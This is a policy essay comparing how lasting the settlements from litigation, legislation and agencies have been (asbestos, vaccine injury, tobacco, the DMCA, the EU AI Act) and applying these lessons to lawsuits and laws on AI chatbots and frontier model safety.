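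A law also needs organised beneficiaries with enough at stake to defend it. The Model Cities programme of the 1960s was meant to concentrate money in about a dozen poor cities. To win votes, its sponsors made 227 congressional districts eligible without increasing the budget, so no city received enough to make the programme worth defending when Congress folded it into another a few years later. A law is also vulnerable when its benefits are delayed. Social Security began collecting payroll taxes in 1937 but was not due to pay pensions until 1942, and Congress brought the first payments forward to 1940 to shore up support.

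Whether a settlement lasts depends as much on the losers as on the winners. Patashnik argues in *Countermobilization* (2023) that policies provoke backlash when they impose losses or overreach. Legislators can compensate the losers, or divide them by offering terms that some prefer to the status quo.

Outright repeal is less common than these stories suggest. Patashnik and Zelizer cite research estimating that a federal spending programme has about a 1% chance of ending in each of its first ten years, so roughly nine in ten should last the decade. The risk rises when the parties' shares of Congress change. Laws that passed over heavy opposition are also more likely to be amended later, though some amendments strengthen them.

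President Obama's health insurance law, the Affordable Care Act, has been a fair test of the theory. It passed in 2010 without a single Republican vote, which Patashnik and Zelizer treated as a bad sign. Republicans kept attacking it, and a repeal bill failed in the Senate in 2017 by 49 to 51. By then millions of people had insurance through the law, and it is still in force. But Patashnik told the Niskanen Center, a think tank, that Congress had repealed some of the measures meant to control costs. The law's benefits have survived better than the provisions that required people to pay.

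### How lawsuits divide people who might agree

Jeb Barnes and Thomas Burke's *How Policy Shapes Politics* (2015) compares three American ways of paying injured people to see whether the choice of institution affects the politics that follow. Social Security pays disabled workers through a government office. People harmed by asbestos mostly have to sue. People harmed by vaccines also had to sue until Congress created a federal compensation programme in 1986.

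Barnes and Burke found that lawsuits tend to split people who might otherwise support the same reform. One company loses a huge verdict while its competitor wins, and one victim gets a fortune while another gets nothing, so they disagree about whether the system needs replacing. Lawsuits also assign blame, which makes a shared fund look like a way of letting the guilty off. The disability programme was controversial when Congress created it, but its costs were predictable and spread across most of the workforce. Opposition faded, and the beneficiaries stayed united against cuts.

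In *Social Change Litigation as Just Another Political Tool*, a review of the book, the law professor Samuel Bagenstos doubts that litigation is the cause. The Affordable Care Act is an administrative scheme, but its uneven costs have kept health-care politics turbulent. He also suspects that the public blamed asbestos companies before the verdicts, and may have been unwilling to let them off whatever the courts decided, because the companies had hidden the danger.

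Three case studies cannot settle this disagreement, but Bagenstos's point about uneven costs seems right and matters for AI. Handing a dispute to an agency would not calm it if the agency's levy fell on OpenAI and spared its rivals. Contrary to two common criticisms of litigation, Barnes and Burke also found that suing did not stop activists from lobbying and that courts adapted to new circumstances more readily than agencies did.

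### Asbestos and vaccines

*Asbestos Litigation Costs, Compensation, and Alternatives* (Carroll, Hensler and colleagues, 2005) reports that about 730,000 people had filed asbestos claims by the end of 2002. Businesses and insurers had spent more than $70 billion. Claimants received about 42 cents of each dollar, 27 cents went to their lawyers and related costs, and 31 cents went to the defence. At least 73 companies had filed for bankruptcy by mid-2004. Members of Congress had introduced at least 15 reform bills, and none had become law.

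The strongest attempt was a $140 billion fund, paid for by companies and insurers, that would have compensated victims without proof of fault. In February 2006 the bill needed 60 Senate votes to overcome a budget objection and got 58 (Insurance Journal, 2006). One supporter was absent because his wife was ill, and the majority leader, Bill Frist, had switched to "no" only to keep the right to call another vote. Their votes would have given the bill the 60 it needed, but it would still have had to pass both houses.

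Some conservatives opposed the bill because they expected taxpayers to end up covering a shortfall, while leading Democrats thought it favoured a few large companies over sick people. Insurers, who were to contribute $46 billion, feared that the lawsuits would continue anyway. Barnes told USC Dornsife, in *What Lies Beneath the Asbestos Crisis*, that certain firms had lobbied hard for a fund and then became some of its biggest opponents after filing for bankruptcy. Bankruptcy had let them move their asbestos claims into trusts, so they no longer needed Congress. People are still filing asbestos lawsuits half a century after the first wave of claims.

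Vaccine litigation looked as if it might end the same way. In the early 1980s parents sued the makers of the whooping cough vaccine, and some companies stopped producing it. Manufacturers at first opposed any fund they would have to finance. But some faced much greater legal exposure than others, and Representative Henry Waxman built a coalition of injured families and some of the companies. As with asbestos, litigation had divided the defendants, but this time the division helped to pass a law. One likely reason is that there were only a handful of vaccine makers, while asbestos claimants had sued at least 8,400 companies and other organisations.

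Under the 1986 act, an injured person claims compensation from a fund financed by a tax on each dose. If the injury is on an official table and began within the listed time, the government has to pay unless it proves another cause. In return, manufacturers got broad protection from lawsuits.

HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026), a monthly report from the federal agency that runs the programme, lists 30,096 petitions since 1988, of which 13,310 had succeeded by August 2026. The fund had paid out $5.67 billion, including about $650 million for lawyers, or 11 cents in the dollar. Successful petitioners received about $378,000 on average. These figures understate overheads because they leave out what the government spends on its own lawyers, staff and judges. But if those costs were as large as the petitioners' legal fees, overheads would still be only about a fifth of the total, compared with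 58% for asbestos. However, cases take two to three years on average, despite a 240-day target in the law.

The programme has also handled thousands of bad claims. Families alleged that vaccines had caused autism, and after the programme's judges rejected the test cases, it dismissed more than 4,300 petitions in fiscal years 2011 and 2012. The programme caused little political conflict for decades, but that may be changing. *Health Secretary Kennedy launches push on vaccine injuries* (Aboulenein) reports a new initiative by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime anti-vaccine activist. A health secretary can change the injury table by regulation, so one who distrusts vaccines could add conditions with doubtful links to vaccines and drain the fund.

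### Tobacco

Mississippi sued the cigarette companies in 1994 to recover what it had spent on treating smokers through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. By 1996 the states had obtained a mass of internal documents and one manufacturer had settled (Greenwold 2019, *Lessons from the Tobacco Master Settlement Agreement of 1998*). The companies then asked Congress for a national deal that would protect them from class actions and punitive damages. Later drafts of the bill dropped the protections and raised the payments. The companies then withdrew and the bill failed (Viscusi and Hersch 2010, *Tobacco Regulation through Litigation*). The companies settled with four states for $36.8 billion and with the other 46 for $206 billion over 25 years.

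The payments depend on how many cigarettes the companies sell, so the deal works like a tax of about 40 cents a pack. It also does much of what a scholar of durable reform might recommend. The deal closed the industry's two main trade associations and barred the companies from lobbying against measures to reduce youth smoking. The losing companies benefited too, because states had to charge new cigarette makers at the same rate, which protected the established companies from cheaper rivals.

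The tobacco companies had paid $208.4 billion by the end of 2025, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. Even Alabama, whose attorney general had refused to sue because he thought the case was weak, has received $2.7 billion. Many states borrowed against future payments, raising $16 billion by 2005, which gave states that had sued the industry a reason to keep it solvent. When an Illinois court ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.2 billion in a separate case in 2003, the company faced a $12 billion bond to appeal. The value of the states' tobacco bonds fell by 20%, and California cancelled a bond sale.

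The settlement has lasted, but little of its money has gone to its stated purpose. Between 2000 and 2005 the states spent 3.5% of the proceeds on tobacco control. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Broken Promises to Our Children* (2026) puts prevention spending at 3.4% of the $21.7 billion that states will collect this fiscal year, a total that also includes tobacco taxes. Viscusi and Hersch object that no state legislature voted on what amounted to a tax. Viscusi had long disputed that smoking cost the states money, so they are not neutral, but the objection is fair. A settlement between OpenAI and the attorneys general suing it could raise the same problem, especially if it gave states a share of the company's revenue.

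### The 1998 copyright bargain

A month before the tobacco deal, Congress settled a dispute over whether an online service was liable when a user posted a pirated file. Courts had disagreed on the question in the mid-1990s. Music and film companies wanted services to be liable, and internet and telephone companies did not. Senators pushed the two sides to negotiate, and Congress put the result into the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which passed the Senate 99 to 0. Under the act, a service that removes a file when the owner complains, and cuts off repeat offenders, generally owes no damages for what its users post.

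YouTube and Facebook grew under this rule, so huge companies soon had a reason to defend it. Copyright owners have been less happy. Viacom sued YouTube for $1 billion in 2007 and settled seven years later. In 2020 the Copyright Office concluded that the balance had tilted too far towards the platforms, but Congress has not changed the main rules. YouTube eased the conflict by letting large owners collect advertising revenue from copies of their work, though individual artists still have to find each copy themselves. The act covers material that users post, so it does not protect an AI company that copies books to train a model.

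| | Asbestos suits | Vaccine programme | Tobacco settlement | Copyright bargain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who made the rule | Judges and juries | Congress | State attorneys general and companies | Congress, after industry talks |
| In use since | Early 1970s | 1988 | 1998 | 1998 |
| Money paid | Over $70 billion by 2002 | $5.67 billion by August 2026 | $208.4 billion by 2025 | No central fund |
| Legal costs | 58% of spending | 11%, without the government's own costs | Billions in fees, on top of other litigation | Platforms and owners pay their own |
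| Who still fights it | Companies, insurers, victims | Vaccine critics, after a long quiet period | Companies, over the size of payments | Copyright owners, now and then |

Asbestos litigation is the oldest of the four, but it survives because nobody can agree on a replacement. The vaccine and copyright laws both came after lawsuits had made the status quo uncomfortable for both sides, and both protected defendants in exchange for a duty. These laws give some hope that AI lawsuits will end in a bargain, although asbestos lawsuits also made both sides uncomfortable and have not led to one.

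### Agencies and the European Union

Agencies can act faster than Congress and usually know more than judges about the industries they regulate, but their rules can change with the presidency. In 2015 the Federal Communications Commission barred internet providers from blocking or slowing down websites. It repealed the rules in 2017 and restored them in 2024, and a federal appeals court struck them down in January 2025.

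That court relied on *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws. Judges must still respect powers that Congress has clearly given to an agency. The decision may make some policies steadier, because a new president's officials can no longer count on judges to defer when they reinterpret a law. It also makes old consumer-protection statutes a weaker basis for regulating AI. The FRONTIER Act's power to suspend a dangerous model would be safer in court, because Congress would have spelled it out.

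Legislation does not guarantee stability either. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and the duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The technical standards that companies needed were late, and dozens of European chief executives had asked for a pause.

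Few companies had yet built much around the high-risk rules, and the delay would take no existing benefit away from anyone. By contrast, the duties on makers of general-purpose models began on schedule in August 2025, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had signed a code of practice on how to comply. Even without a repeal, postponing rules favours companies that waited over those that prepared.

### Chatbot deaths and the social media verdicts

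No fund or agency compensates people harmed by chatbots, so their families sue. After a judge allowed the *Garcia* case to proceed, Character.AI and Google, which had licensed the start-up's technology and hired its founders, began to settle. *AI Litigation Roundup* (Ryan, Baptista and Lee, 2026) reports several such settlements since January 2026.

OpenAI faces a larger group of cases. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide, sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They claimed that ChatGPT is a defective product and that OpenAI was negligent, and later added a claim of intentional misconduct, which could lead to punitive damages. In February 2026 California's courts combined about a dozen similar suits into one proceeding, so a single judge can manage the evidence and decide the questions they share.

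Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, in what Ryan and colleagues call the first state enforcement action of its kind. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, Calvert (2026) expects other plaintiffs to use the suit as a model and legislators to learn from it which problems might need a statute. Eight more attorneys general announced suits in October.

These cases resemble the vaccine dispute in that only a few companies make the most widely used chatbots, so they could all negotiate together. A vaccine-style fund would be much harder to design, though. Doctors can list the injuries a vaccine is known to cause and how soon they appear, but a suicide usually has several causes, and no such list could establish when to presume that a chatbot was one of them.

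The 2026 trials over social media are the best guide to what juries might do. In March a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in the state's case over children's safety. A day later a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a young woman who blamed Instagram and YouTube for harming her as a child. Appeals could reduce or reverse both awards. Six million dollars is trivial to Meta and Google, but thousands of similar claims are pending, and 2,000 awards of that size would cost $12 billion. By September Meta had reached a large settlement with state attorneys general over alleged harm to minors, so the social media lawsuits may be following the same path as the tobacco lawsuits.

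### Whether courts are too slow

Wilf-Townsend's argument that litigation moves too slowly for AI is hard to dismiss. In the first three months of 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue doubled to nearly $20 billion, while the *New York Times* case against OpenAI went from a request for chatbot logs (docket entry 1,082) to a letter about an expert's deposition (entry 1,266). The history of tobacco litigation also supports him, since smokers began suing in the 1950s but their lawsuits had little effect on policy until the 1990s. He thinks lawmakers should rely more on agency rules, clear limits on liability, independent auditors and faster court procedures.

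People who favour lawsuits reply that they force companies to disclose what they knew and push legislators to act. The states' tobacco documents are good evidence of the first effect. The second has been surprisingly quick for chatbots:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Megan Garcia sues Character Technologies |
| May 2025 | New York requires AI companions to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts |
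| August 2025 | Adam Raine's parents sue OpenAI |
| October 2025 | California enacts SB 243, its companion chatbot law |

SB 243 requires companies to publish a procedure for users who talk about suicide, and to remind children at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine. People harmed by a violation can sue. Garcia campaigned for the bill, so its connection to her lawsuit is strong. The lawsuit may have had less influence on New York's law, because news coverage and other complaints about chatbots were also increasing at the time. Ryan and colleagues count dozens of similar bills, pending or enacted, across the country.

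Both laws passed before any jury had decided a chatbot death case. The complaint and the publicity prompted them, so the slowness of trials mattered less than Wilf-Townsend's argument suggests. But disclosure usually depends on a case getting far enough for the company to hand over its files and for somebody to make them public. Families who need money have good reason to settle quietly, while attorneys general can hold out for disclosure. Minnesota's tobacco settlement opened millions of pages of company documents to the public, and a state suing OpenAI could demand the same.

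The new laws are also modest. Governor Newsom signed SB 243 but vetoed a stricter bill that would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably cause certain harms. Lawsuits can put a subject on a legislature's agenda without determining how much the legislature will do.

### Which venue suits which dispute

This ranking reflects how well a settlement would hold once reached, so Congress places high even on subjects where it is unlikely to act soon.

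| Subject | Most durable | Second | Third | Least durable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Congress | Private licences | Courts | Agencies |
| Likeness | State legislatures | Congress | Courts | Private contracts |
| Speech | Supreme Court | Legislatures that follow its test | Lower courts | Agencies |
| Safety | Congress, with an agency it has clearly empowered | States and the EU | Injury suits | Voluntary commitments |

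A statute is the most likely to produce a lasting copyright settlement because it can bind owners and developers who would never sign a deal with each other. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 has lasted because copyright owners and internet companies both helped to write it, so a law that let developers train on copyrighted work for free, or banned such training, would probably not last as long. Licences come second because each one gives a publisher income to protect, but they expire and leave out most individual artists. Fair use rulings depend heavily on the product and the evidence, so the next defendant can easily claim that its case is different. The Copyright Office can only advise on who owes payment.

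Few organised groups oppose likeness laws, and New York's 1903 statute is still in force. States can also fix a badly drafted law quickly. Congress is better placed to make platforms remove copies, because platforms operate nationally and Section 230 blocks many state rules. Courts have protected individual performers such as Bette Midler, but only after a costly lawsuit. An actors' union can win protection by contract, but it covers only the union's members and ends with the contract.

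Only the Supreme Court can finally decide how far the First Amendment protects AI companies and their users. But a ruling can last a long time without settling the dispute. Opponents of *Citizens United* are still trying to reverse it after sixteen years. The most stable outcome would be a narrow decision that tells legislators which disclosures they may require, much as the Court's 1976 decisions told states which death penalty laws they could pass. Agencies are the least likely to produce a lasting settlement, because giving an official broad discretion over what AI companies say would invite political abuse and then lawsuits.

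Safety is the hardest of the four to settle because its benefit is a disaster that doesn't happen, so nobody receives a payment they would fight to keep. A safety law would need other defenders, such as auditors who earn a living from it, insurers who rely on the audits and companies that have already paid to comply. The FRONTIER Act would create some of these by requiring large developers to hire licensed assessors. State laws have begun to do the same on a smaller scale, but Congress can preempt them. The EU can make any company that sells there comply, but it has a poor record on deadlines. Injury suits come after the harm, and the damages from a catastrophe could exceed any developer's assets. Voluntary commitments carry no penalty, and a new administration or chief executive can drop them.

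The Price-Anderson Act is a precedent for a safety bargain that has lasted. Since 1957 it has limited what nuclear reactor operators owe after an accident. In exchange, they must carry insurance and, since 1975, contribute to a shared fund if one of them has a disaster. Congress has renewed the act repeatedly, most recently in 2024 for another 40 years. Critics call the limit a subsidy that weakens the incentive to be careful, and the same objection would apply to AI. But the nuclear industry also has a regulator that can shut down a reactor, and an AI bargain that copied the liability limit without that power would be much worse for the public.
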